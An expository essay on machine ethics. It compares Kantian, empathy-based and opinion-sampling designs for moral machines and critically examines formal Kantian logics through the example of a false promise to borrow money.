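# Kantian, empathy-based and opinion-sampling designs for moral machines

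## What a moral machine is, and three ways to build one

Machine ethics is the field that tries to give computers and robots the ability to make moral decisions. It lies between computer science and moral philosophy, and some of its practitioners call it artificial morality or computational ethics. Unlike the older field of computer ethics, which studies what people do with their machines, it studies what the machines themselves do and how to build them to act acceptably.

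Much of the case for machine ethics rests on the difficulty of predicting how complex systems will behave. Hundreds of engineers, often in separate companies, contribute to such a system, and Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) pointed out in *Why Machine Ethics?* that no single person may grasp how the finished product will respond to new inputs. Designers cannot settle the right response in advance to a situation they cannot foresee, so the system needs a way to assess its own options. In their example, Allen had driven from Texas to California without using a particular credit card. When he tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, the card company's computer refused the purchase because it had no record of purchases along the way. The stakes were low, but they went on to ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused someone they loved a life-saving operation.

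### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Many machines have moral effects without making moral decisions. In 2006, James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, drew the distinctions that most of the field still uses, and he later restated them twice.

His weakest category is the *ethical impact agent*, any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robot jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as camel riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near. A cash machine pays out the right amount because its programmers made it count correctly, although it contains no representation of honesty.

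An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. It is usually compared to a chess program, which represents the board, determines which moves are legal and calculates a good one. Moor said that such a machine acts from ethics, whereas a cash machine merely acts according to it. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts that are about something). The standard example is a normal adult human.

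Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents because he thought full agency was too high a target and implicit agency too low. An artificial moral agent is roughly an explicit agent, a machine that represents moral considerations and uses them to judge or choose actions. How well a given design fits depends on how strictly one reads Moor. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he wrote that an explicit agent would have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. He dropped that qualification two years later in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a version for general readers. A neural network that has learned from examples and holds no stated rules fits the looser definition more easily than the stricter one. But Moor allowed in both pieces that ethical insight might come from training a network, and in the earlier one he conceded that the line between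 implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

Researchers still discuss the typology, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed its value to regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act. Its weakness is that Moor never defined "agent", an omission that Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) criticized in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of systems that researchers had built or specified. They also cited a stricter definition from the philosopher Himma, which requires an agent to have intentional mental states. A moral agent must also choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. The watch does not meet this definition of an agent. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argued that Moor's "weaker" ethical agents, meaning everything below his top category, are not agents at all.

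Most builders avoid the dispute over whether machines can be genuine moral agents. Allen and colleagues put off that question and described the engineering problem as getting machines to act *as if* they were moral agents. This seems good enough for comparing designs, because a machine's actions help or harm people in the same way whether or not it is a genuine moral agent.

Moor suggested two ways to judge whether a machine is good at ethics. One can compare its decisions with those of humans, or ask it to justify them. He preferred justifications, because humans so often disagree about the decisions. That preference favours a machine that reasons from a principle, since it can cite the principle as its justification. A machine that predicts human verdicts should do well on the comparison but may have few reasons to offer. Moor also distinguished being competent to make a decision from being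 entitled to make it. For example, a robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she could still justifiably prefer to choose it herself.

### Normative or descriptive, top-down or bottom-up

Normative ethics concerns what one ought to do, and descriptive ethics concerns what people think one ought to do. "Most people find it rude to ignore a friend's phone call" is a descriptive claim, which a poll could confirm or refute. "One ought to answer when a friend calls" is a normative claim, and it could be false even if everybody believed it. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of the large surveys of the field, lists normative and descriptive performance as separate criteria for testing, so a machine could do well on one and badly on the other.

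Some philosophers think that bringing human psychology into machine ethics confuses ethics with psychology. But Allen and colleagues argued that anyone who insists that machine ethics ignore the facts of psychology is taking a premature stand on whether moral competence depends on having the right emotional reactions.

Designs can also be divided by method, a distinction that goes back to Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005). In a top-down design, programmers encode stated moral principles and the machine applies them to cases. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns whatever pattern it finds in a set of cases or judgements. Hybrid designs combine the two methods.

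*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues that people underrate two attractions of top-down designs: one can predict what the machine will do and inspect how it reached a decision. But Allen and colleagues observed that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and that some would require a computer to trace the endless consequences of an act.

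The clearest argument for working from the bottom up comes from the work on Delphi, a system that predicts people's moral judgements of everyday situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons for this approach in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. First, machines apply abstract rules badly when the rules conflict. In "lying to protect my loved one's feelings", for example, the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting people one loves. Second, researchers put a good deal of their own morality into a machine when they write its principles themselves, and less when they collect other people's judgements. They admitted that collecting judgements doesn't remove the researchers' influence entirely. A machine that learns from a crowd also learns the crowd's prejudices, so they favour adding top-down constraints in the end.

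Jiang and colleagues call Delphi's framework "bottom-up, descriptive and example based", and contrast it with approaches that are top-down, prescriptive and based on rules. These features are naturally grouped together, but they can occur separately. Zhong and colleagues list systems that draw their examples from experts as well as from the general public. Someone who trains a machine on the verdicts of professional ethicists is working bottom-up, but may well want the correct answer rather than the common one. Programming the customs of a town into a machine as rules would be top-down but descriptive.

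### The three families

The phrase "Kantian machine" comes from Thomas Powers's *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006). Powers took up the first formulation of Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the command to act only on principles that one could will everyone to act on. He thought the theory a good candidate because it generates rules for action, and computers can handle rules. The machine's input is a maxim, the principle an agent acts on, which states the action, its purpose and, in some versions, the circumstances. The machine then applies the universalisation test, in which it supposes that everyone acts on the maxim and checks whether willing this produces a contradiction. It outputs a verdict that the maxim is forbidden or permitted and, if it is forbidden, the contradiction that explains why. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as a contradiction, and Powers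 considered three accounts of how the reasoning might go.

"Smithian" is a label for a looser group of empathy-based designs. Some start from the moral theory of Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher and economist. Others share with him only the idea that moral judgement begins with how things are for the people concerned. The input is a description of a situation and everyone the action affects, including their needs and, as far as possible, their feelings. In Smith's own scheme, the computation would have two stages. The first is sympathy, which for Smith means sharing another's feeling by imagining oneself in that person's situation. The second is the verdict of the impartial spectator, an imagined, informed observer with no stake in the matter, whose approval sets the moral standard. The output is approval or disapproval or, in a machine that acts, a choice that gives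 weight to how others fare. The machine may not need feelings of its own for this. Moor suggested giving a robot without emotions a database of human needs and the behaviour that signals them, so that it could understand people through inference instead of empathy.

Descriptive machines take their standard from the moral judgements people actually make. Their builders gather these judgements, sometimes in very large numbers, and the machine predicts them, samples from them or combines them. Given a description of a situation, it may return the single verdict people would most probably give, the spread of their verdicts, or one policy produced by aggregation, which turns many differing judgements into one. Delphi returns a single verdict, rating "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*,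 described the system as trained on descriptive ethical judgements. They had called it "the first unified model of descriptive ethics". A critical reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), quotes and disputes that phrase, arguing that a model that issues moral judgements inevitably creates and reinforces norms.

There are also consequentialist machines, which score each available action by the good and harm it would cause, and virtue-based machines, which are designed to act as someone of good character would. Zhong and colleagues describe examples of both.

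Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight library databases and followed up related work to find 49 papers describing 48 machines that were explicitly sensitive to ethical considerations and specified in enough detail to build. The machines were hard to sort by moral theory. Two philosophers and a computer scientist assessed each one, and after several rounds they still disagreed on four of the papers, which they labelled "ambiguous". The team also wrote to 45 of the systems' creators. Of the 18 who replied, 12 asked for changes or additions, mostly small ones.

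The survey by Zhong and colleagues lists four papers under Kant's categorical imperative and nine under judgements gathered from the general public. It has no heading for empathy or for Smith, which suggests that the Smithian designs are only loosely related. The survey aims to be representative and doesn't claim to be complete, so the counts are a poor guide to how much work each family has attracted.

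### Karli's letter

A single case can be used to compare the three kinds of design. Karli wants money to travel. She asks her AI assistant to write to her friend Jan, asking for the money and promising to repay it, though she does not intend to. The case suits a Kantian design because Kant used nearly the same example, a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will not keep. It also suits an empathy-based design, because it has a victim with feelings, and an opinion-sampling design, because almost anyone would have an opinion about it.

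All three designs need information about Karli's intention, which the finished letter would conceal. If the assistant has no sign of it, the request looks like any other request for a loan letter, and a better moral theory will not help. The case also contains two acts, Karli's promise and the assistant's drafting of it, and each design must specify which one it judges.

A Kantian machine must then find the maxim. One candidate is "I will promise repayment without meaning it, in order to get money for travel". Another is "I will write whatever letters my user asks for", but this is too general because it leaves out the lie. A maxim that mentioned Jan by name, the date and the destination would be too specific. It would fit hardly anyone else, so imagining that everyone acted on it would reveal little. The machine also needs some everyday knowledge of promising, including why a promise persuades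 anyone to hand over money and what lenders do once they stop believing promises. Without that knowledge, it cannot find a contradiction. Moor thought computers' lack of such common sense was probably the most serious objection to the whole field, though language models have since narrowed this gap a great deal. How rich Jan is and what the neighbours would think are irrelevant to the test.

A Smithian machine must have some idea of what the money means to Jan, what Jan believes about Karli, and how Jan would feel on discovering the truth. It must also model Karli, whose longing to travel is real and whose motive an observer might or might not share. Because Jan is not in the conversation, nearly everything the machine can learn about Jan comes from Karli, who has a reason to distort it. The machine therefore needs some way to correct for a one-sided account before it consults a spectator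 who is supposed to be informed.

The descriptive machine needs a stock of human judgements about cases similar enough to this one, and a description of the case to match against them. It does not need a theory of promising or a model of Jan. The choice of description matters because "asking a friend for a loan", "lying to a friend for money" and "helping someone write a letter" all describe what Karli wants, but people would judge them differently. The machine's builders must also decide in advance whose judgements count and what it should report when those people disagree.

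## Kantian machines that test whether a rule could hold for everyone

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argued that people must act only on maxims they could will everyone to act on. Philosophers call this the Formula of Universal Law. Applied to Karli's letter, the test is whether she could will, without contradiction, that everyone act on her maxim. Kant thought every rational person would have to give the same answer. Someone applying the Golden Rule would instead ask whether Karli would want others to treat her as she plans to treat Jan, so the answer would depend on what she wants.

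A maxim can fail in two ways. Sometimes one cannot conceive of it as a universal law, which philosophers call a contradiction in conception. In other cases one can conceive of a world where everyone acts on it but cannot consistently will that world, which is a contradiction in the will. Kant linked contradictions in conception to strict duties, such as the duty not to make false promises, and contradictions in the will to looser duties, such as the duty to help others.

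### Three readings of "contradiction"

Programming this test requires deciding what the machine should look for, and Kant's example of the false promise supports more than one answer. If everyone in need of money borrowed it by falsely promising to repay, nobody would believe such promises. Kant concluded that a universal law of this kind "would make the promise itself and the end to be accomplished by it impossible". The borrower could neither make the promise nor get the money, and interpreters disagree about which of these failures matters. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, sorted their views into three readings, and the builders of Kantian machines have largely followed her.

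On the logical reading, the action becomes inconceivable if everyone does it. If everyone broke promises to repay, the practice of making them would die out, and we would have to imagine Karli making such a promise in a world that has none. This reading works for actions that depend on a convention, but it handles violence badly. Korsgaard imagines a mother whose maxim is to kill any child who cries at night more than average, so that she can get enough sleep. Killing would still be possible even if every mother did this. Paul Dietrichson, who defended the logical reading, treated a similar case as a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard rejects his solution because it would make the duty not to kill one's children a loose one, like the duty to be helpful.

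On the teleological reading, actions and instincts have natural purposes, and a maxim fails if its universal use would defeat them. Kant argued this way against suicide. He thought self-love exists to preserve life, so a system of nature in which it led people to end their lives would contradict itself. But someone who wants to die need not care about the purpose of self-preservation, and can will that both the instinct and its purpose disappear. A machine that used this reading would also need someone to write it a list of nature's purposes.

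Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve the agent's purpose once everyone used it for that purpose. This failure is a practical contradiction. Karli's false promise can get her money only because most people's promises are honest. If she wills that everyone in her position lie, she wills that the lie stop working while also planning to rely on it. Korsgaard's main argument is that Kant already had this notion of contradiction. He held that to will an end, rather than merely wish for it, is to regard oneself as its cause, and so to will the means. A person who wills an end and also wills that her means to it be useless therefore contradicts herself in this sense.

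The practical reading helps answer Hegel's objection that Kant's test is empty. There is nothing contradictory about a world without property or promises, so Hegel concluded that Kant must have assumed that these things ought to exist. Korsgaard replies that Kant needs no such assumption, because the false promiser himself wants promising to exist so that he can use it.

Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous*, divided Hegel's charge into three claims: no duties follow from the formula, it cannot test duties that come from elsewhere, and immoral acts can pass it. Korsgaard's reply is fairly strong against the claim that the formula tests nothing, but weaker against the claim that immoral acts can pass, and she admits that some do. For example, a man who kills for revenge wants his enemy dead, and he could still achieve this if everyone killed for revenge. She thinks another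 of Kant's principles, the Formula of Humanity, handles such cases easily.

### Powers's three options

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) extended Powers's argument that Kant's theory suits computers because it generates rules. A consequentialist machine needs data about the world before and after an action, and more data as the action affects more people. A Kantian machine examines only the structure of the action, so it treats an act that affects one person the same as an act that affects a million. This reduces the computation needed, but critics of Kant would count the same feature as a defect.

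Powers thought a "simulacrum" of ethical deliberation would be enough for the machine, and remarked that a great many humans may do no better.

The simplest of Powers's options was plain consistency, in which the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts. His earlier paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), described a machine that checks a maxim for consistency and then sorts the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. He worried that the check might be vacuous, because it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. "I will promise to repay and then not repay" is dishonest but not contradictory, since people do this all the time. To find a contradiction, the machine needs what Powers called "buttressing" rules, which in Karli's case would include facts about when lenders believe borrowers.

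His next option, commonsense practical reasoning, allows for exceptions. It uses a non-monotonic logic, in which learning a new fact can force one to withdraw a conclusion, unlike in ordinary logic. A machine might conclude by default that Jan will believe Karli's promise, then withdraw the conclusion on learning that Karli has cheated Jan before. This approach seems to suit promises, since almost any generalisation about when people trust each other has exceptions.

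The remaining option was coherence, which Powers compared to belief revision, the study of how to restore consistency when new information conflicts with existing beliefs. The machine would compare a proposed maxim with the commitments it already had and work out what to give up if they conflicted. The result would depend heavily on its initial commitments, because a set of cruel commitments can be coherent.

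### Singh's proofs

Singh, then at Harvard, turned the Formula of Universal Law into working code. She used Isabelle, a theorem prover that checks proofs in a logic the user defines and can also search for proofs. She began with Dyadic Deontic Logic, a logic of obligation with statements such as "A is obligatory in context B". Other researchers had already put this logic into Isabelle, and Singh added about 100 lines, including Kant's formula as a new axiom.

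In her system, a maxim has three parts (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G. In the case of the false promise, C is being short of cash, A is promising falsely to repay a loan, and G is getting money easily. She took this structure from Onora O'Neill, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on Kant's test. Singh then needed three definitions:

- An agent *s* wills the maxim if, in every possible world, *s* does A whenever C holds. In symbols, C → A(*s*) is true at every world.
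- The maxim is effective for *s* if the goal comes about exactly when *s* wills the maxim, so that *s* wills (C, A, G) ↔ G.
- The maxim is not universalisable if it stops being effective for *s* when everybody wills it.

Singh's axiom forbids any well-formed maxim that is not universalisable. "Well-formed" excludes maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal. Singh found that the axiom led to inconsistency without this condition. She considers this philosophically interesting because the literature on Kant had not discussed it. She also used Nitpick, a program that searches for counterexamples, to show that Kant's formula does not follow from the logic of obligation alone and that the logic remains consistent when the formula is added.

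Singh tried the system on two problems from the literature. One is the complaint that Kant's ban on lying would also cover jokes. Korsgaard had answered that a lie achieves its purpose only if someone believes it, whereas a joke can amuse people who know it is untrue. Singh therefore defined a lie as a maxim of knowingly uttering a falsehood for a goal that requires someone to believe it, and a joke as the same act with a goal that does not. She also assumed a "convention of trust": if everyone utters falsehoods about some statement, nobody will believe that statement. The theorem prover Isabelle then proved that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

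The other problem concerns a murderer, Bill, who comes to your door looking for Sara. She is at home, and you want to tell him that she is out. If everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing them, so the formula seems to forbid the lie. Korsgaard pointed out that Bill cannot announce his plan, so he must suppose that you do not know he is a murderer. He would therefore believe you even in a world where everyone lies to people they know to be murderers. Your maxim is to lie to a liar, which Singh's system classified as permissible. Korsgaard accepted that the argument would not cover a murderer who announced his intentions, and thought one should refuse to answer him.

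These proofs show less than they appear to. Singh notes that the proof about the murderer uses none of the common-sense assumptions she supplied about belief, because they were too weak to produce a prohibition. The scripts for the other two proofs have a similar gap. Proof steps in Isabelle cite the assumptions they depend on, and the steps that show lying is prohibited cite Kant's formula and the assumptions that the maxim is well-formed and its circumstances hold, but not the definition of a lie or the convention of trust.

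The definition of "well-formed" seems responsible. Singh wanted to exclude maxims whose circumstances guarantee the goal or the act. But her formula requires "if C then G" and "if C then A(*s*)" to be false in every possible world. In standard logic, a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So the circumstances of a well-formed maxim always hold, its goal is never achieved, and the agent never performs the act. An agent who never performs the act does not will the maxim in Singh's sense, so no world exists in which everyone wills it, and the maxim counts as not universalisable by default.

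Read literally, then, the axiom forbids every well-formed maxim. The proof that joking is permissible would have to rest on assumptions that conflict with the axiom. Isabelle checked the proofs correctly, and Korsgaard's arguments about jokes and murderers are unaffected. The definition looks easy to repair by requiring only that C hold without G, and without the act, in some possible world. But someone would then have to check that the axiom was still consistent and rerun the proofs.

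Singh also wrote eight tests of how faithfully a formalisation follows Kant. She compared her system with the bare logic of obligation and with a partial formalisation that Moshe Kroy published in 1976, which she coded in Isabelle. Kroy's core principle is that whatever is permissible for one person is permissible for everyone.

| Test | Bare logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's formula is stronger than the logic of obligation | Fails | Passes | Passes |
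| An obligation for one person is an obligation for everyone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| A duty to do A and B is the same as a duty to do A and a duty to do B | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| It prohibits actions that are impossible to universalise | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| It evaluates maxims instead of bare acts | Fails | Fails | Passes |
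| It can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as false promising | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| It can prohibit natural acts, such as murder | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Singh's system passes all eight tests, Kroy's passes two and the bare logic passes none. Singh checked her system against the tests as she was building it, so a perfect score is not very surprising. More seriously, none of the tests checks whether the system permits an innocent maxim. A system that prohibited everything would do well on the tests about murder and false promising.

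### Olson's proof about Karli

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, April 2026) presents a logic called FULL, short for Formula of the Universal Law Logic. The example of Karli's promise to Jan comes from this paper. Olson uses the practical reading, as Singh does, but wanted to derive the contradiction from principles about what it is to will something, whereas Singh defined effectiveness directly.

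A maxim in FULL has only two parts, an action and a purpose. The most important rules about willing are these:

- Nobody wills something and also wills its opposite.
- Whoever wills something wills everything it implies.
- Whoever acts for a purpose takes the action to be a cause of that purpose.
- Whoever wills anything at all must be alive.

In Karli's maxim, the action is making Jan a false promise of repayment, and the purpose is having money to travel. The logic turns this maxim into a universal law by replacing names with variables. The agent and anyone named in the purpose become "everyone", while anyone named only in the action becomes "someone". The resulting law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone.

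Olson then gives the machine three background facts:

- **B1.** Someone other than Karli also wills to have travel money.
- **B2.** Promising to repay gets a person travel money only if the person who receives the promise believes it.
- **B3.** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof supposes that Karli wills both the universal law and her own maxim, and looks for a contradiction:

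1. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money make a false promise. By B1, somebody else wants travel money, so she wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
2. By B3, nobody in that world believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, promising to repay does not get anyone travel money in that world. Karli therefore wills that her own false promise to Jan not get her the money.
4. Karli also wills to act on her maxim. In doing so she takes the false promise to be her means, so she wills that it get her the money.
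5. She wills that the promise cause her to have travel money and that it not cause this. Nobody can consistently will both, so acting on the maxim is impermissible.

This is the Kantian verdict on the false promise, and it comes with the kind of explanation Moor wanted from a machine. The explanation is that Karli's plan depends on other people not doing what she does.

The proof covers Karli's promise but not the assistant's drafting of the letter, which needs its own maxim, such as "I will compose deceptive requests for loans in order to get my users the money". If every assistant did this, lenders would presumably stop believing such letters, and the letters would no longer get anyone a loan. The assistant's maxim fails for much the same reason as Karli's. It would fail even if the assistant didn't want any money for itself, because the test only concerns the purpose in the maxim.

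The weak point in Olson's proof is B3, under which a single false promise anywhere stops everyone from believing promises to repay. People make false promises every day, so by B3 nobody believes any promise to repay, and by B2 no such promise gets anyone travel money. That is plainly untrue, and it also leads the machine to forbid honest borrowing. Suppose Karli intends to repay Jan. If the machine's background facts include one false promise by anyone in the world, it can prove that Karli's honest promise will not get her the money. Since she wills that it should, the machine finds a contradiction and forbids the loan.

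B3 also makes universalisation unnecessary. In FULL, acting on a maxim implies performing the action, so Karli's maxim already contains one false promise, her own. By B3, that promise is enough to make Jan disbelieve it. The machine can therefore derive the contradiction and reach the right answer without B1 and without assuming that anyone else lies.

Korsgaard's version is more plausible. She wrote that people believe promises only if promises are "normally true", and that a practice can survive some violations but not universal ones. Olson accepts this and says future versions will need quantifiers such as "few" and "most", because promising survives occasional defeats.

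But replacing "nobody" with "most people" would take more than a small edit. B1 gives Karli one fellow traveller, and one extra liar would not make most promises false. The machine would need a rough estimate of how many borrowers want money for travel. If travellers were a small minority, they could all lie and most promises would still be honest, so Karli's maxim might pass. But it would fail if lenders learned to distrust travellers in particular. Kant's own version covered anyone who believed himself to be in need, a much larger group. So the verdict on Karli could depend on whether one describes her purpose as getting money or as getting money to travel.

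### Perfect and imperfect duties

Unlike Singh's system, FULL can also separate the duties Kant considered strict from those he considered loose. Olson's example of a loose duty begins with the maxim "I will not help others in order to have time for leisure". The background facts are that everyone wills to have leisure time and that nobody can stay alive without some help, such as being fed as an infant or treated by a doctor when ill.

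If everyone who wanted leisure refused to help, nobody would help Karli, and she would not be alive. But she has to be alive to will anything, so she wills both that she is alive and that she is not. The maxim is therefore impermissible, and Olson concludes that Karli must help someone at some point.

In the false promise case, the contradiction concerned the maxim's purpose of having travel money. Olson classifies this as a contradiction in conception. It produces a perfect duty, so Karli must never make false promises for that purpose. In the helping case, the contradiction concerned something that every will requires, whatever its purpose. This is a contradiction in the will, and it produces an imperfect duty, so Karli must help sometimes and to some extent.

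The duty to help has weaker support than the duty not to lie. *Why positive duties cannot be derived from Kant's Formula of Universal Law* argues that the formula can at best show what people must not do. Olson derives obligations from prohibitions by defining an action as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Taken literally, this definition gives Karli a duty to help someone *in order to have leisure time*, which is a strange reason to help. And even if it is wrong for her to have a policy of never helping, she could drop the policy and still never help anyone.

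Murder raises a different difficulty. Olson borrows Korsgaard's example of someone who wants to kill a rival for a job, and describes Karli's purpose as being hired over Jan and *securely* possessing the job. If everyone killed their rivals, someone who wanted the job would kill Karli, so she would not possess it securely. The argument depends on the word "securely", which Korsgaard defends by arguing that to want something is to want to be secure in having it. This is plausible for a job, but someone who kills for revenge has what they wanted as soon as the victim is dead and doesn't need to keep it secure.

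FULL might still detect a contradiction in revenge killing. If somebody wanted revenge on Karli, the universal law would imply her death, which would conflict with the rule that she must be alive to will anything. But this would be a contradiction in the will, so Olson's definitions would only give Karli an imperfect duty to refrain from revenge killings sometimes and to some extent. Olson notes that philosophers disagree about how to classify murder, and that Barbara Herman, another leading interpreter of Kant, thinks it does involve a contradiction in the will. Anyone who builds Herman's view into FULL will have to change the duty that follows from such a contradiction.

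Including purposes has a clear advantage in other cases. A surgeon and a murderer may both cut someone with a knife. A machine that had only the rule "do not harm" would forbid the surgery unless its programmers had added an exception. In FULL, the surgeon's maxim passes because cutting a willing patient to save her life would still work if everyone did it for that purpose.

### Who describes the action

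Singh and Olson both assume that someone will give the machine a suitable maxim. This is a large assumption, because a person can describe the same action in many ways and the verdict may change with the description.

People might tailor their maxims to pass the test. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". If every John Doe lied, lenders would hardly notice, so the maxim passes although it ought to fail. Singh admits that her system cannot distinguish morally relevant circumstances from irrelevant ones. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims for this reason, and replacing names with variables removes John Doe. Leaving out circumstances also excludes those that matter, and Olson hopes to find a safe way to bring them back.

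Even with circumstances removed, someone can still tailor the description of the act. Olson points out that if Karli murders Jan, she also "destroys a collection of cells". A machine might permit this, since people destroy collections of cells whenever they cook dinner. Karli could also truthfully describe her plan as "writing to a friend in order to get money to travel". Because this description leaves out the lie, the machine would find no contradiction, as the plan would still work if everyone followed it.

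Innocent maxims can also fail the test. Pomona College's *Discussion of Kant's Cases* (2023), a set of course notes, takes two examples from Henry Allison's commentary on the *Groundwork*. In the first, someone decides to play tennis at 10am on Sunday because the courts will not be crowded then. If everyone did so, the courts would be packed and the plan would not work, yet there is nothing wrong with it. In the second, someone decides to buy clockwork trains but never sell them. If everyone did so, nobody could buy one because nobody would be selling.

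Allison replies that these are not genuine maxims. He defines a maxim as a general policy that someone consciously adopts, so a plan for Sunday morning is too specific, as is a false promise to a particular person on a particular date. According to Pomona College's notes, people may not think in such general terms, because they often excuse bad behaviour by telling themselves it is "just this once". For example, Karli might sincerely regard her letter as an exception for one trip.

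*Formulating Maxims* proposes keeping names, dates and times out of maxims, a rule that a programmer could easily apply. It excludes maxims that mention John Doe or Sunday at 10am. But "I will play tennis when the courts are usually empty" contains no date or time, and it still seems to defeat itself if everyone adopts it.

Korsgaard replies that the formula tests whether a reason is good enough to act on, so the maxim has to include the agent's reason. One of Dietrichson's examples was a mother who plans to kill any baby that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard objects that this is not a proper maxim, because a baby's weight is not recognisable as a reason to kill it. She takes a similar approach to someone who becomes a doctor to make a living. If everyone became a doctor, nobody would grow food, but this person wants a profession with certain features, not medicine as such. Stating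 those features more precisely brings one closer to the reason that needs testing. The tennis player presumably wants a free court, and would happily come at another hour if Sunday morning filled up. If everyone were equally flexible, they would spread out over the week.

O'Neill's related answer is that a maxim is the underlying principle that guides a person's more detailed intentions, so it leaves out most of the detail of a particular plan. On this view, Karli's underlying principle is something like deceiving people when she needs their money, and Jan and the trip are incidental. Herman argues that people need some moral knowledge before they can form a maxim. They learn what she calls rules of moral salience, which help them notice the features of a situation that matter morally. Someone with a normal upbringing notices that Karli's letter contains a lie, and would not describe a murder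 as destroying cells.

These replies seem reasonable as accounts of how people reason, but they are a problem for anyone who hoped that a machine could do without human moral judgement. Singh gives the example of a man who wants to marry another man and share his life with him. Critics take his maxim to be that, being a man, he will marry a man for this purpose. They say it fails the test because sexual reproduction would stop if all men married men. Kantians answer that his maxim is really to marry the man he loves, for the same purpose, and that this passes. The logic is the same in both cases, so choosing between the maxims requires understanding that people generally marry for love and that the sex of one's partner is not the reason.

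Some Kantians think it was a mistake to expect more from the formula. As Freyenhagen recounts, one response to Hegel is that Kant wrote the *Groundwork* to clarify and justify the highest principle of morality, and used examples such as the false promise only to illustrate it. On this reading, Kant assumed his readers already accepted these duties. Piper (2012), in *Kant's Self-Legislation Procedure Reconsidered*, argues that Kant's wider philosophy undermines attempts to turn the formula into a procedure for deriving particular duties, though she finds a weaker role for the two contradiction tests.

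Olson claims that FULL reduces how much moral intuition people must put into a machine, but concedes that it may not remove the need entirely. This claim is about right for the false promise example. The facts Olson supplies are about borrowing and belief, not right or wrong, but it took moral judgement to describe Karli's act as a false promise. Deciding which of an agent's purposes to include also takes judgement, and the verdict on murder depends on that decision.

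Singh proposes that an "input parser" should eventually turn real situations into maxims. She imagines a military drone that must decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. The parser might produce a maxim of bombing, in wartime, a factory next to a hospital to end the war early. Whoever designs the parser must decide whether the hospital belongs in that maxim. Singh suggests heuristics about moral relevance might help, or a machine might learn to write maxims from data. If the data came from people's descriptions of moral situations, a top-down Kantian machine would depend on bottom-up learning for its most important step.

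## Machines that respect persons or weigh several duties

The Formula of Universal Law permits some killings, and Korsgaard relied on Kant's Formula of Humanity to rule them out. It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, "never merely as a means, but also always as an end". The word "merely" matters because people use each other constantly, and mostly innocently. Karli uses a taxi driver to get to the airport, but the driver has agreed to the trip and earns money from it. If Karli borrowed money from Jan on a false promise to repay it, Jan would be agreeing to a loan, not a gift. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) explains that Kant condemns the false promise because it depends on deceiving the lender and forces the lender into a situation without consent.

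A machine that applied this formula would have to work out which people an action uses and whether the action is also done for their sake, without having to estimate how many liars it takes to destroy trust in promises.

### Means and ends in a causal model

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) turned the formula into a program. They wanted a version precise enough to evaluate a particular action in a particular situation, and were not trying to settle what Kant meant.

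The programmer first describes the situation by listing the available actions, the background conditions and the possible consequences, each of which is either true or false. Equations then define what causes what. In the simplest example, the light comes on if someone presses the switch and the bulb is not broken, and the person can read if the light is on. The programmer also lists the goals of each action and the people who matter morally, including the agent. Finally, an "affect relation" records which actions and consequences affect which people, and whether for better or worse.

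One event causes another, in this model, if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The program checks this by switching the first event off and recalculating. The definitions that matter are these:

- **End.** An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person for the better and none of its goals affects that person for the worse.
- **Means, Reading 1.** An action treats a person as a means if the action, or something it causes, both affects that person and helps to bring about a goal.
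- **Means, Reading 2.** An action treats a person as a means if the action, or anything it causes, affects that person, whether or not this serves a goal.
- **Permissibility.** An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end.

Their version of the false promise has Bob borrowing 100 dollars from Alice, which he means to keep forever. The only action is borrowing, and the only consequence is that Bob keeps the money. That consequence is also his goal. The affect relation records that the borrowing and the keeping are both good for Bob and bad for Alice. The program then reasons as follows:

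1. Borrowing affects Alice. If Bob had not borrowed, he would not be keeping her money, so the borrowing causes his goal. He therefore treats Alice as a means, on either reading.
2. Bob's only goal is bad for Alice, so he does not treat her as an end.
3. He treats Alice as a means but not as an end, so the action is impermissible.

Bob also treats himself as a means, since the borrowing affects him too, but he benefits from the goal and so counts as an end.

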